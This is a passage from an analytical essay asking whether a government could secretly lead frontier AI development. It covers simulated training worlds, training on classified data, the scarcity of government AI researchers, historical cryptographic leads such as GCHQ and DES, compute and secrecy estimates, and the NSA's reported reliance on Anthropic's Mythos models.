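AI companies now buy simulations on a large scale. Most are the simulated workplaces described earlier, which a small industry builds to order. These are better than simulated battlefields for training an AI system to do office work. In September 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on simulated workplaces over the following year.

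Companies also build simulators called learned world models. A conventional simulator like JSBSim calculates what happens next from equations, while a learned world model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of video to predict the next image from the previous ones and the user's actions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a written description, such as one of a flooded street, into a scene that a person or a program can move around in. It generates 24 images a second, and nobody has to program how the water behaves.

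Google DeepMind has used such scenes to test SIMA 2, a program that plays video games. The company built it on Google's Gemini language model and trained it in a range of commercial games. SIMA 2 then completed some tasks in games it had never seen and in worlds that Genie 3 had just generated. This is more transfer than any published military system has shown, although Gemini's general knowledge probably explains much of it.

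Simulated worlds generated by AI models have serious faults as a training ground for war. Genie 3 could keep a scene consistent for only a few minutes, and it generates what is likely to look right instead of calculating physical outcomes, such as whether a missile hits. A simulator built on the equations of flight is therefore better for studying how an F-16 handles at low speed. But variety matters more than precision when training an AI system to cope with unfamiliar places, and companies are ahead of governments in generating varied worlds.

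Militaries might still contribute to world models, because the recordings a world model is trained on limit how good it can be. Years of drone video, radar tracks and logs from real operations could teach a model what war looks like far better than public video can. That advantage would come from the data and would not depend on the old simulators.

### Training on classified data

Classified data may be the strongest remaining form of premise 2, because no company can buy or invent it. It includes satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and radar signals, reports from human sources, and records of past operations. Much of it is hard to use. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the January strategy orders the Pentagon's branches to meet a four-year-old goal of making their data centrally available for AI training,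 which they evidently had not yet done.

Training on military data has clear benefits for military tasks. A model trained on thousands of labelled images of one type of missile launcher, including some taken under nets and in snow, will detect that launcher in new images more reliably than a model trained only on parade photographs. A model trained on an agency's past reports can learn the agency's abbreviations and which kinds of source turned out to be wrong.

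It is less clear what the same data would add to a model's general ability. Another million reports on troop movements would teach a frontier model more about that subject but very little about chemistry or contract law. Intercepted messages are a possible exception because they may contain huge amounts of ordinary conversation, but that is what the public internet has most of. Operational records look more promising because they show plans and their outcomes. However, there are far fewer of them, and a plan may have succeeded because the enemy made a mistake rather than because the plan was good.

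Finance offers a rough precedent. In 2023 Bloomberg trained its own language model on text that was about half financial documents, which the company had collected over decades. In later tests, GPT-4 did better on several financial tasks without access to those archives. This suggests that private data in one field does not make up for a large lead in general training, even in that field. It does not show that the data was useless, because Bloomberg's model was also much smaller. It usually works better to add the private data to the strongest general model, which a government would have to get from a company.

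MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Models such as Anthropic's Claude already answered questions in classified settings, including about targets in Iran, but they only read the classified material they were given and did not learn from it. Under the plan, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and only company staff with security clearances could see it, according to The Decoder's summary. Tests with unclassified data would come first.

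Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026) reported in May on deals to use AI on classified systems, which are not evidence that training on classified data has begun. If such training does begin, it will be the in-between case described at the start, closer to having access to AI than to building it.

Classified information is harder to protect when a model is trained on it than when the model only reads it. A database can check each person's clearance before it opens a file. Once a model has trained on the file, the contents are spread across its weights and mixed with everything else, so developers cannot restrict access to them separately. For example, if a model trains on reports that name a secret informant in a foreign ministry, a supply officer with no right to know the name might ask a harmless question about that ministry and receive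 the name in the answer. Developers can train a model to refuse such questions, but users regularly find ways around refusals. Keeping the model off the public internet would not help, because the officer is already inside the network.

The Pentagon could train a separate model for each group of people cleared to see the same secrets. This would be safer, but it would split the data into small portions and multiply the computing needed when the agencies are already short of chips. Alternatively, the Pentagon could keep the secrets in a database and let the model look up only the files that the user is allowed to open. This is close to what it does now and already provides part of the benefit.

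A model trained on classified data becomes classified itself. The company that makes it cannot sell it to ordinary customers, whose payments and feedback support the next frontier model, and cannot safely copy what the model has learned into its public products. Any advantage from the data would stay in the military version, which would need retraining every time the company released a better model.

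## Where the researchers work

A government needs people with the right expertise to train its own model, or to keep retraining a company's model on secret data. Premise 3 depends on its being able to assemble them. Governments have assembled teams of experts before, most famously to build the atomic bomb, but very few AI researchers work for a government today.

### First jobs and pay

The best current figures cover people who have just finished an AI doctorate in the United States or Canada. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes them from a yearly survey of university computing departments. In 2024, 62.75% of the new PhDs (288 people) went into industry, 31.59% (145) into academia and 1.96% (nine) into government.

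Industry's share has fallen from its 2022 peak only because universities hired more people (145, up from 79). Government hired nine, up from two in 2021, but that is still the size of a small team at one company.

The survey probably understates how many researchers the American government can draw on. Graduates who join defence contractors presumably count as industry hires, and some people move into government later. But AI graduates already preferred other employers in 2020. When CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, surveyed 254 recent AI PhDs from leading American universities that year, 80% planned a career in American academia or industry.

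Pay is one reason top AI researchers work at companies rather than for the government. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a report on how the government could bring in outside experts during an AI crisis, puts top researchers' yearly pay at the leading companies in the millions or even tens of millions of dollars. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, which was exceptional even for the industry. One year of that offer would pay more than 300 federal employees at the top of the scale.

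A government could afford to compete for researchers. Five hundred of them at $5 million each would cost $2.5 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the Pentagon requested for the AI Arsenal. The difficulty is political, because Congress would have to let hundreds of public employees earn more than ten times the president's salary. The government could avoid this by having a contractor run the laboratory, as it does at Livermore, but Congress would still see how much the laboratory cost.

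### Clearances, shares and secrecy

Citizenship rules out many candidates regardless of pay. Only American citizens can get a security clearance, apart from narrow exceptions that give foreigners limited access. According to Stanford HAI, 55% of the people who earned doctorates in AI software fields at American universities in 2024 were nonresidents. The share without citizenship was probably higher, since official statistics usually count foreigners with permanent residence as residents. Some of these graduates will become citizens, but that takes years.

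Citizens also have to wait for clearances. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances, reports that a contractor's employee waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance in the latest fiscal 2026 figures. The investigation took 97 days and the decision took 126. GAO, Congress's auditing office, found that average times for these clearances increased from fiscal 2022 to 2025.

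Other official figures look better. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) says the investigation stage for high-risk jobs, including those with Top Secret clearances, shortened from 157 days to 60. It also says about 80% of people being vetted can start work before the final decision.

Both figures are less encouraging for AI researchers than they seem. The 60-day figure excludes the slowest tenth of cases, which probably include many people with foreign relatives and colleagues. The 80% figure covers every kind of government job, including low-risk ones, and uses data from only about half of the agencies. LawAI's interviewees said that some agencies restrict people with provisional clearances so heavily that they can do little useful work.

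Researchers who take federal jobs may have to give up part of their wealth, because AI companies pay partly in shares and owning them can create a conflict of interest. LawAI expects few people to sell their shares for a short spell in government. Past drug use is another obstacle, because some agencies tolerate almost none.

Limits on publishing probably deter academics from classified projects more than they deter company researchers. A scientist on a classified project cannot build a reputation through papers. Staff at the leading companies have already accepted much of this restriction, because their employers keep most training methods secret. In return, they get high pay and the freedom to leave for a competitor.

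Classified networks also tend to have older tools, as the intelligence agencies' chip shortage showed, so a researcher used to the best current model might have to do without it.

### Los Alamos, Bletchley Park and the NSA

Nearly all of these barriers are rules that a government made and could change. In the Second World War the American government set several of them aside. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. Army security officers distrusted Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director at Los Alamos, because of his links to communists, but General Leslie Groves ordered them to clear him. The policy also let in Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team and passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

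Britain recruited just as freely for its codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, hiring Alan Turing and other mathematicians largely through personal contacts at Cambridge and Oxford. So a state can get leading scientists to work in secret, for modest pay, on a problem it considers vital.

But the conditions were unusual. Many of the physicists had fled from the Nazis, and they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Hardly any other employers were competing with the government for them. Their main alternative was to work at a university, but many universities had also turned to war research, and Los Alamos generally based academics' pay on what their universities had paid them. Nuclear fission also had no commercial market in 1942. Anyone who wanted to work on the most exciting problem in physics, with the best equipment, had to join the secret project.

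The NSA is a better precedent for peacetime. It has hired strong mathematicians for decades, and people often call it the country's largest employer of mathematicians. For much of that time, though, few companies wanted number theorists, and anyone who wanted to break foreign codes for a living had to work for the government. Finance and technology companies later began to compete for mathematicians. Jim Simons worked as a codebreaker for a government contractor in the 1960s and later became a billionaire by applying mathematics to trading.

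AI in 2026 is different in each of these respects. The United States has fought in Iran and Venezuela, but neither conflict has made researchers feel that their country's survival depends on their work. Several rival employers pay researchers millions, and companies own the best models and most of the chips. A war with China could restore the sense of emergency, but researchers would still have competing employers unless the government also took over those employers' work.

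A scare can sometimes mobilise scientists without a war. The Washington Examiner's *Will Trump’s AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?* recalls the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, which led to an American mobilisation of talent without precedent in peacetime. However, much of that effort went into educating new scientists. A student who began a doctorate in 2027 would probably finish after 2030, which is too late if the companies' forecasts are roughly right. Most people who worked on the Apollo programme worked for contractors, not for NASA.

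xAI is the best evidence for premise 3. It started in 2023 with about a dozen researchers, and by early 2025 it had the Colossus supercomputer and a competitive model. A newcomer with enough money can therefore assemble a strong team in about two years. A government could presumably try the same if it offered similar pay and hired foreigners, but its only advantage over companies would be an appeal to patriotism.

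Some experts doubt that a project managed directly by the government would work. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, argues in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025) that nearly all the leading research teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind or OpenAI. This is roughly true of American teams but overlooks Chinese ones such as DeepSeek's. Laye also cites a forecasting workshop of six professional forecasters and five policy experts, where there was considerable scepticism about such a project, partly because of where the talent was. Eleven people's opinions are weak evidence, but their point about talent agrees with the career figures.

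### Reserves, commissions and contractors

The American government has mostly looked for ways to use experts who work for someone else. The exception is special pay, which helps it hire experts of its own. In Memorandum 11, the White House tells agencies to use their special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) likewise recommends raising technical salaries through powers that the federal personnel office already has.

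Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* goes further and asks Congress for a separate AI pay system outside the federal caps. Congress has done something similar for the Pentagon's cybersecurity staff. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, also wants the government to pay for graduate degrees in return for a period of service, which would build lasting capacity, but slowly.

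The Trump administration launched the Tech Force in late 2025 to place a thousand engineers in federal agencies. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, said that the government relied heavily on contractors and lacked "homegrown talent" in AI, according to Fox Business' *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government*. He wanted talent to stay in government for the long term, but the programme partly borrows its engineers, since it expects many of them to move to companies when it ends. Their job is to modernise government software, so even if they all stayed, the Tech Force wouldn't produce a team that can train a frontier model.

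Memorandum 11 also calls for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government, who would help when needed. It only requires officials to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve within 120 days, by 3 October, although the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) refers to "establishing" it. No report of the reserve in operation seems to have appeared by late November, and Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that it has no funding of its own and no law behind it.

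LawAI had proposed a similar reserve, whose members would get their clearances in advance and keep their ordinary jobs until a crisis came. This would avoid the wait for clearances, but the government would be borrowing company staff, and only for short periods. The companies might need the same people in a crisis. The reserve also could not build a frontier model, because that takes hundreds of people working full-time for a year or more.

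The Army's version is smaller. In June 2025 it made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir and the chief product officer of OpenAI. Officials expected each to serve about 120 hours a year, or three working weeks. They can advise generals on what to buy and whom to hire, but they spend the rest of the year using their expertise for their employers.

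Company staff with security clearances do much more of the practical work. They can install a model on a classified network or train it on secret data without becoming federal employees, so they mostly avoid the rules on personal shareholdings. The government gets their expertise, but they still work for the company, which can move them to other work when the contract ends.

Federal rules require an agency to have enough in-house expertise to judge a contractor's work, and even that is in short supply. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which LawAI's interviewee considered the government's leading group for testing AI, had just over 20 staff in late 2025. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 AI specialists in 2024, but some of them soon left. One interviewee said the national laboratories have more expertise than people generally realise. Nobody outside the NSA can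 say how much expertise it has.

### AI systems as researchers

A state would need far fewer people if AI systems could do the research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so they need outside confirmation. The same month, its system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

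These findings are compatible. Suppose an AI system takes over 26% of the work and finishes it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

By this formula, the pace would double only once the system did half of the work. The real relation is less simple, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and experiments take computing time however quickly someone thinks of them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues see evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but find it less clear how much this will speed up AI development.

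The same reasoning applies to staff. If a laboratory needs 1,000 researchers and AI systems replace 26% of their work, it still needs 740, far more than the government has recruited. If they replace 95%, it needs only 50. A government could find 50 people, give them security clearances and pay them, so premise 3 could become much more plausible within a few years. But those 50 would be the hardest to find, since they would decide which research is worth doing.

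The state would also need the best model before it could replace human researchers with AI. Companies use their best models before their customers can, so their own research speeds up first. An agency that bought the model would lack the company's code and records of past experiments, which probably make the model much more useful as a researcher. Companies' standard terms also forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones, although a government could negotiate an exception. It could instead download an open model, whose weights anyone may use, but the best open models are weaker than the best closed ones.

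Automated researchers also need computing power, both to run and to test their ideas. A company with ten times as many chips as the government could run ten times as many automated researchers. Automation would therefore replace the government's shortage of people with a shortage of computing power, unless the government could take over both the companies' chips and their models.

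## Whether a government could be ahead in secret

The shortages of chips and staff described so far are the ones outsiders can see, and a government might hide its best work. According to premise 4, secrecy is even an advantage. Turchin concludes that a secret agency "would always outperform the current state of public knowledge" because it can read open research and publish nothing. He says governments have used this advantage before to dominate cryptography, and he thinks the NSA and the Chinese government are the most likely to have such a project.

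The first step, absorbing open research, is realistic. Gilbert Herrera, who took over the NSA's Research Directorate in 2021, said in The Record's *The NSA’s research chief on emerging tech* (2023) that part of the directorate's job is to be the agency's "eyes and ears" for research in universities and industry. But reading every paper is not enough to know how to build what the papers describe. Authors usually leave out the failed attempts and much of the engineering, which a reader has to rediscover with chips and experienced staff.

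An agency should be compared with AI companies, which also know the public research and have secrets of their own, so whichever has the better secrets is ahead. Turchin instead compares the agency with the public. By that reasoning, every AI company that reads papers and holds something back is also ahead.

AI companies now keep much of their research secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, training data and training method. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months to protect its lead. Some developers, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, still publish their methods in detail, but OpenAI and Google can read those papers as easily as the NSA can.

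An agency could also try to learn the companies' secrets by hiring their staff, spying on foreign developers or asking American ones for help. Learning them would give it an advantage that no single company has. It would still have to repeat the large experiments that companies use to learn what works, or obtain all the results.

Turchin's better argument is that an AI system only as powerful as a civilian one could achieve much more in the hands of a nuclear superpower, which can combine it with sensor networks, secret data and other weapons. This is plausible, but a government could do this with a company's model, so the argument supports the idea that a government could be first through access to such a model rather than by building its own.

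### Public-key cryptography and DES

Government cryptographers have been ahead in secret before. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which somebody had to deliver safely. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. The receiver could publish one key that anyone could use to lock a message, and keep a different key that unlocked it. Ellis could not find any mathematics that worked this way, but Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found some in one evening in 1973.

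Cocks relied on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is extremely hard. A toy example in the form now in common use starts with the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33. The receiver publishes 33 and the exponent 3, and keeps the exponent 7 secret. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily calculate the 7. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power of 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The receiver does the same with the power of 7:

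4³ = 64, which leaves 31

31⁷ = 27,512,614,111, which leaves 4

If the primes are hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who sees the published numbers and the coded message cannot recover the original message in any reasonable time.

In 1974 another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976, and three researchers at MIT found Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997. It had been six years ahead with the general idea, about four with Cocks's method and two with Williamson's. It seems to have made little use of any of them in that time, partly because computers were too slow, and the public versions came to protect the internet.

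The second precedent is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the American government adopted for unclassified data in 1977. The NSA had reviewed the design, and neither it nor IBM would fully explain the tables that DES uses to scramble data, so critics suspected a planted weakness. In 1990 the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the coded versions differ. Differences that occur more often than they would by chance reveal parts of the key.

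This attack quickly broke several similar ciphers. DES resisted it well, because an attacker needed about 140 trillion chosen messages. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, explained that IBM's team had known about the attack in 1974 and had chosen the cipher's tables to resist it. The team kept this secret after talking to the NSA, which already knew about the attack. The NSA was therefore at least 16 years ahead of academic researchers, but it had not been ahead of IBM for long, if at all.

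The lead was also uneven. DES is much less resistant to linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published in 1993, so its designers had probably not anticipated that method. Leads may also have shortened as more academics took up cryptography. In 1995 the NSA corrected a flaw in a standard for fingerprinting files without describing it, and French researchers published an attack on the original version three years later. Historians can only measure leads that have come to light, so the NSA may have had longer ones.

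Turchin's explanation does not fit these cases well. Around 1970 there was hardly any open research on cryptography to absorb. GCHQ and the NSA were ahead because they employed most of the people who worked on the subject, whereas companies employ most AI researchers. The agencies' discoveries also needed almost no equipment. Cocks worked out his method in his head at home, where security rules barred him from writing it down. Someone at the NSA could have an equally good idea about AI training, but would need a lot of chips to find out whether it worked at scale, and far more to build a frontier model.

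### The chips and power for a secret frontier model

Suppose that in December 2026 an American agency secretly has a better general model than any company. It would have had a security motive to build one. Fortune (2024) reported that the White House was worried that someone might infiltrate or poison the models agencies were adopting, since Silicon Valley drove the technology. Turchin writes that looking for the most serious projects in open sources is useless because governments will keep them secret. That may be true of their documents, but we can estimate the physical needs of a project this large.

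Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest training runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year. A run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP is therefore a reasonable guess for a leading model trained by the summer of 2026. If chips like Nvidia's H100 achieve 35% of their 16-bit speed for 100 days, the number required is:

2 × 10²⁷ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 670,000

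That is about fifteen El Capitans, and slightly less than Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. If the site used as much electricity per unit of computing as Colossus 2, it would need about 630 megawatts, as much as half a million American homes use on average. At Colossus's price per chip, the hardware would cost $23 billion. Training at 8-bit precision could roughly halve all these figures.

The agency would also have needed many chips for experiments before the final run. If it used the same 670,000 chips and started in October 2025, it would have had nearly twice the computing power of the largest site known at the time.

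Better methods would reduce the requirements and are the most plausible way to keep such a project small. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months as methods improve. At that rate, an agency's advantage in efficiency corresponds to this many months of lead:

lead in months = 8 × log₂(efficiency advantage)

| Efficiency advantage over companies | H100-equivalents | Power | Hardware cost | Lead in methods |
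|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 670,000 | 630 MW | $23 billion | None |
| 3 times | 220,000 | 210 MW | $7.8 billion | 13 months |
| 10 times | 67,000 | 63 MW | $2.3 billion | 27 months |
| 30 times | 22,000 | 21 MW | $0.8 billion | 39 months |

The figures in months are rough, because Epoch AI's range for the halving time is about five to fourteen months. An agency would also need a lead over the companies' secret methods, not only the published ones. So to shrink its project to the size of one and a half El Capitans, it would have to stay more than two years ahead of thousands of well-paid researchers who have far more chips for experiments. GCHQ managed a lead that long when it had hardly any competition. That would be much harder in AI, though one brilliant discovery could make it possible.

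### What a state could hide, and for how long

**Chip orders** are among the easier traces of such a project to disguise. Amazon and other cloud companies already run classified networks and could include an agency's chips in their own orders. The agency could probably hide 67,000 chips this way for years. An order for 670,000 would equal about 3% of all the leading AI chips delivered worldwide by the end of 2025. The statistics are too imprecise to rule out a hidden order of that size, but many people at the manufacturer and the cloud company would have to know about it, and other customers would be waiting for the same chips. It might stay hidden for a year or so.

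**Electricity and construction** are hard to hide, but a data centre's purpose can be kept secret. The NSA's data centre in Utah, which opened in about 2014, has a capacity of 65 megawatts, close to the ten-times row of the table. Journalists reported its location, cost and demand for power before it opened, but could not see what its computers did. A small secret project could run inside such a building indefinitely. A site ten times as large could not pass for an ordinary government data centre, so the agency would have to disguise it as a company's. Satellite images would not show who was really using the site, but the supposed owner's staff and customers might start to wonder.

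The Manhattan Project shows that a government can hide the purpose of a large project from its public in wartime. Some 75,000 people lived at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1945, and most of those who worked there did not know they were enriching uranium for a bomb. The project's purpose stayed hidden from the American public for about three years, but Soviet spies learned of it much sooner.

The **absence of researchers** from scientific journals gave away part of that secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Silence would be less revealing in AI today because company researchers already publish less. But if several hundred experienced people left the leading companies for undisclosed jobs, former colleagues and recruiters would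 notice within months. Nobody has reported such departures, and only nine new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into government in 2024. However, a team of thirty could probably stay hidden for years, especially inside a contractor.

**Money** can stay secret the longest. The government concealed the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs its spy satellites, from 1961 to 1992. Two years later, senators complained that they had not understood how much its new headquarters was costing, about $300 million. The government could therefore plausibly hide a $2.3 billion computer in the intelligence budget for a decade. The full $23 billion would be almost 30% of what Congress gave the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2026. Even if that spending were spread over two years, other programmes would have to shrink noticeably, or Congress would have to add money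 that it and the White House kept out of the published total.

None of these traces has appeared on the scale implied by the first row of the table. This makes a secret project without better methods very unlikely, but it is only weak evidence against one at the bottom of the table.

### The NSA and Mythos

A government's behaviour can also reveal whether it has a secret lead. Turchin gives the example of British codebreakers in the Second World War, who could infer that Germany had no comparable codebreaking machines because it did not switch to harder codes. Similarly, an agency with a better AI model of its own should be less eager to use a company's.

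According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), two sources said in April 2026 that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for wider release. Reuters repeated the claim about the NSA but could not immediately verify it (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

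Later reports made stronger claims. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed an account that the NSA was using the model to attack foreign networks, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, a summary of New York Times reporting, the White House chief of staff personally approved the arrangement. The contract was to bar the model from processing Americans' data. Mythos was reportedly the only short-term solution for the NSA's classified networks because they were short of new chips.

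The NSA's access then proved unreliable. The Commerce Department reportedly restricted exports of Mythos 5, a later version, from 12 to 30 June (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). Anthropic pulled back the release, and some NSA analysts learned that they would lose the model, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One source thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. An agency with a better system of its own would not have depended on Anthropic's for the same work.

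In the same episode, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An American official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised test in which the NSA's own specialists looked for weaknesses in internal networks.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that by August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models, and that the agency was taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. This is weaker evidence than the use of Mythos in operations, because an agency that defends networks would want to test every model an attacker might use, even if it had a better one.

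Other military buyers behave similarly. Fortune (2026) reports that before the dispute with Anthropic, Claude was one of the few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks, where it ran through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon. An Army team that provides language models to soldiers told the U.S. Army's *ARMY INTELLIGENCE* that it "does not train LLMs" and uses open models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral, though that team would be unlikely to know about a secret NSA project.

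### The research director's surprise

Herrera's public remarks also suggest that the NSA had not anticipated the language models. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, he told The Record that AI was developing "much faster than I ever expected". He called its progress in writing "beyond belief" and was only starting to think that it might help with scientific research.

WIRED interviewed Herrera in March 2024, and its writer got the impression that ChatGPT's success had stunned the NSA. Herrera himself was more guarded, saying that everybody had learned from ChatGPT what enough data and computing power could do, and that the NSA had taken part in research leading up to it for more than 20 years.

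The intelligence official's statement that AI had surprised him is decent evidence that the NSA had no better language model in early 2023. He would have reason to conceal a secret programme, but he could have done so by describing the agency's interest in general terms, without volunteering that he was surprised. His statement is weaker evidence about December 2026, because the NSA has had more than three years to respond.

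### How far such evidence counts

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh these facts:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the fact if there is a hidden lead ÷ probability if there is none)

The probabilities below are guesses, meant only to show how the reasoning works. A "general lead" means having a better all-round model than any company, and a "code-breaking lead" means having a secret advantage in code-breaking alone.

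| Fact | General lead | Code-breaking lead only | No hidden lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA works to keep Mythos | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Agencies seek money for chips to run commercial models | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| The NSA's research chief says in 2023 that AI surprised him | 70% | 90% | 90% |

Suppose someone initially gives a hidden general lead a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. The NSA's effort to keep Mythos is three times as likely without such a lead as with one, which lowers the odds to 1 to 57, or about 1.7%. Including the other two facts lowers the chance to about 0.5%.

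That last step probably goes too far, because the three facts are not independent. A project so secret that most of the NSA had never heard of it would explain all three. The people running it might even want the rest of the agency to buy commercial models as cover. British commanders did something similar in the Second World War when they sent aircraft to "discover" convoys that codebreakers had already located. A fair estimate is between 0.5% and 1.7%, though a reader who began at 20% would end up with a figure several times higher.

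These facts are not evidence for or against a secret lead in code-breaking. An agency that could secretly break a foreign cipher would still need chips, and would still want Mythos to write software, search for flaws in networks and summarise documents. Its head of research could still be amazed by a chatbot.

Changes at the Pentagon's AI office have added to the suspicion of secrecy but are weak evidence either way. Vincent reported in November 2026 that the office had removed its priorities and structure from its public website after becoming the Super Intelligence Office. The leadership page now lists only the head, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, and an unnamed source said its director had left the post and several other senior jobs were vacant.

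A reorganisation with vacant posts or a general dislike of publicity would explain this. A hidden breakthrough would explain it less well, because a secret project would never have been on the website, and deleting pages attracts reporters. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that reorganising is normal but that who runs Maven is not a minor detail. His complaint is about accountability, which is a good reason to want the information restored even if the office has nothing remarkable to hide.

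### Leads in code-breaking

A secret lead in a narrow area, such as codebreaking, is much more plausible. The NSA has decades of experience with codes, data that no company has, and a budget that could cover a few thousand chips without anyone noticing. A specialised system for breaking ciphers would have no commercial customers, so companies would have less reason to build a rival. Such a system is also closer to the narrow AI that Turchin had in mind.

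But companies have also started to make discoveries in this field. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The three bodies said jointly that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to encryption that should resist quantum computers. It also told them to remove several methods that it does not approve for government use, some of which protect ordinary websites.

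Outsiders do not know what the companies found. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, calls the weaknesses "previously unknown". An official said they were different from the theoretical results on cryptography that Anthropic had published earlier that week. The NSA warned that foreign adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock once AI breakthroughs matured (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed the call to upgrade in a rare joint statement, according to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026).

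The obvious interpretation of the warning is that companies found weaknesses the NSA did not know about. If so, the agency has lost at least part of its old lead and learns of some discoveries only because companies choose to share them. But the NSA may also have known about the weaknesses for years. It could have used them against foreign targets, and once several companies had found them too, it would have had to protect American systems before anyone else found them. In that case, its earlier advice to change encryption because of quantum computers would have been a convenient way to fix the problem without revealing it. The NSA did something similar with DES, when it helped protect the cipher against an attack that it kept secret.

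The public evidence does not show which of these is true. In either case, the NSA must now assume that a company with a strong enough model may find the same weakness. A secret lead in code-breaking is therefore possible in 2026, but the NSA could not count on keeping it for 16 years, as long as it kept the attack on DES secret.

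## How a government could take control of a private developer

If a secret lead is unlikely because companies have most of the chips, the researchers and the best models, a government could try to take control of a company instead. American officials have several options, from buying a model on their own terms to nationalising the developer. The milder options only give the government access to a model, while the harsher ones would let it command the company but have hardly been used on AI developers so far.

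### Contract terms

An ordinary purchase gives a government no say over what the developer trains next or who else may use it. The seller can also set conditions for the government. In late 2026 Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.2, a model for cybersecurity work, on an Amazon cloud reserved for American government use. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), security teams at public bodies can use it only if they pass Anthropic's verification programme and meet further requirements. They have good reason to apply, because some organisations in an earlier trial reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. However, those organisations counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were.

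A government that is a large customer can also set conditions. It can ask the developer to remove restrictions or install a copy of its model on the government's network, and threaten to take its business elsewhere. This gives the government access rather than control, unless the company needs the money too much to refuse. In 2026 the Pentagon tried this kind of pressure on Anthropic.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

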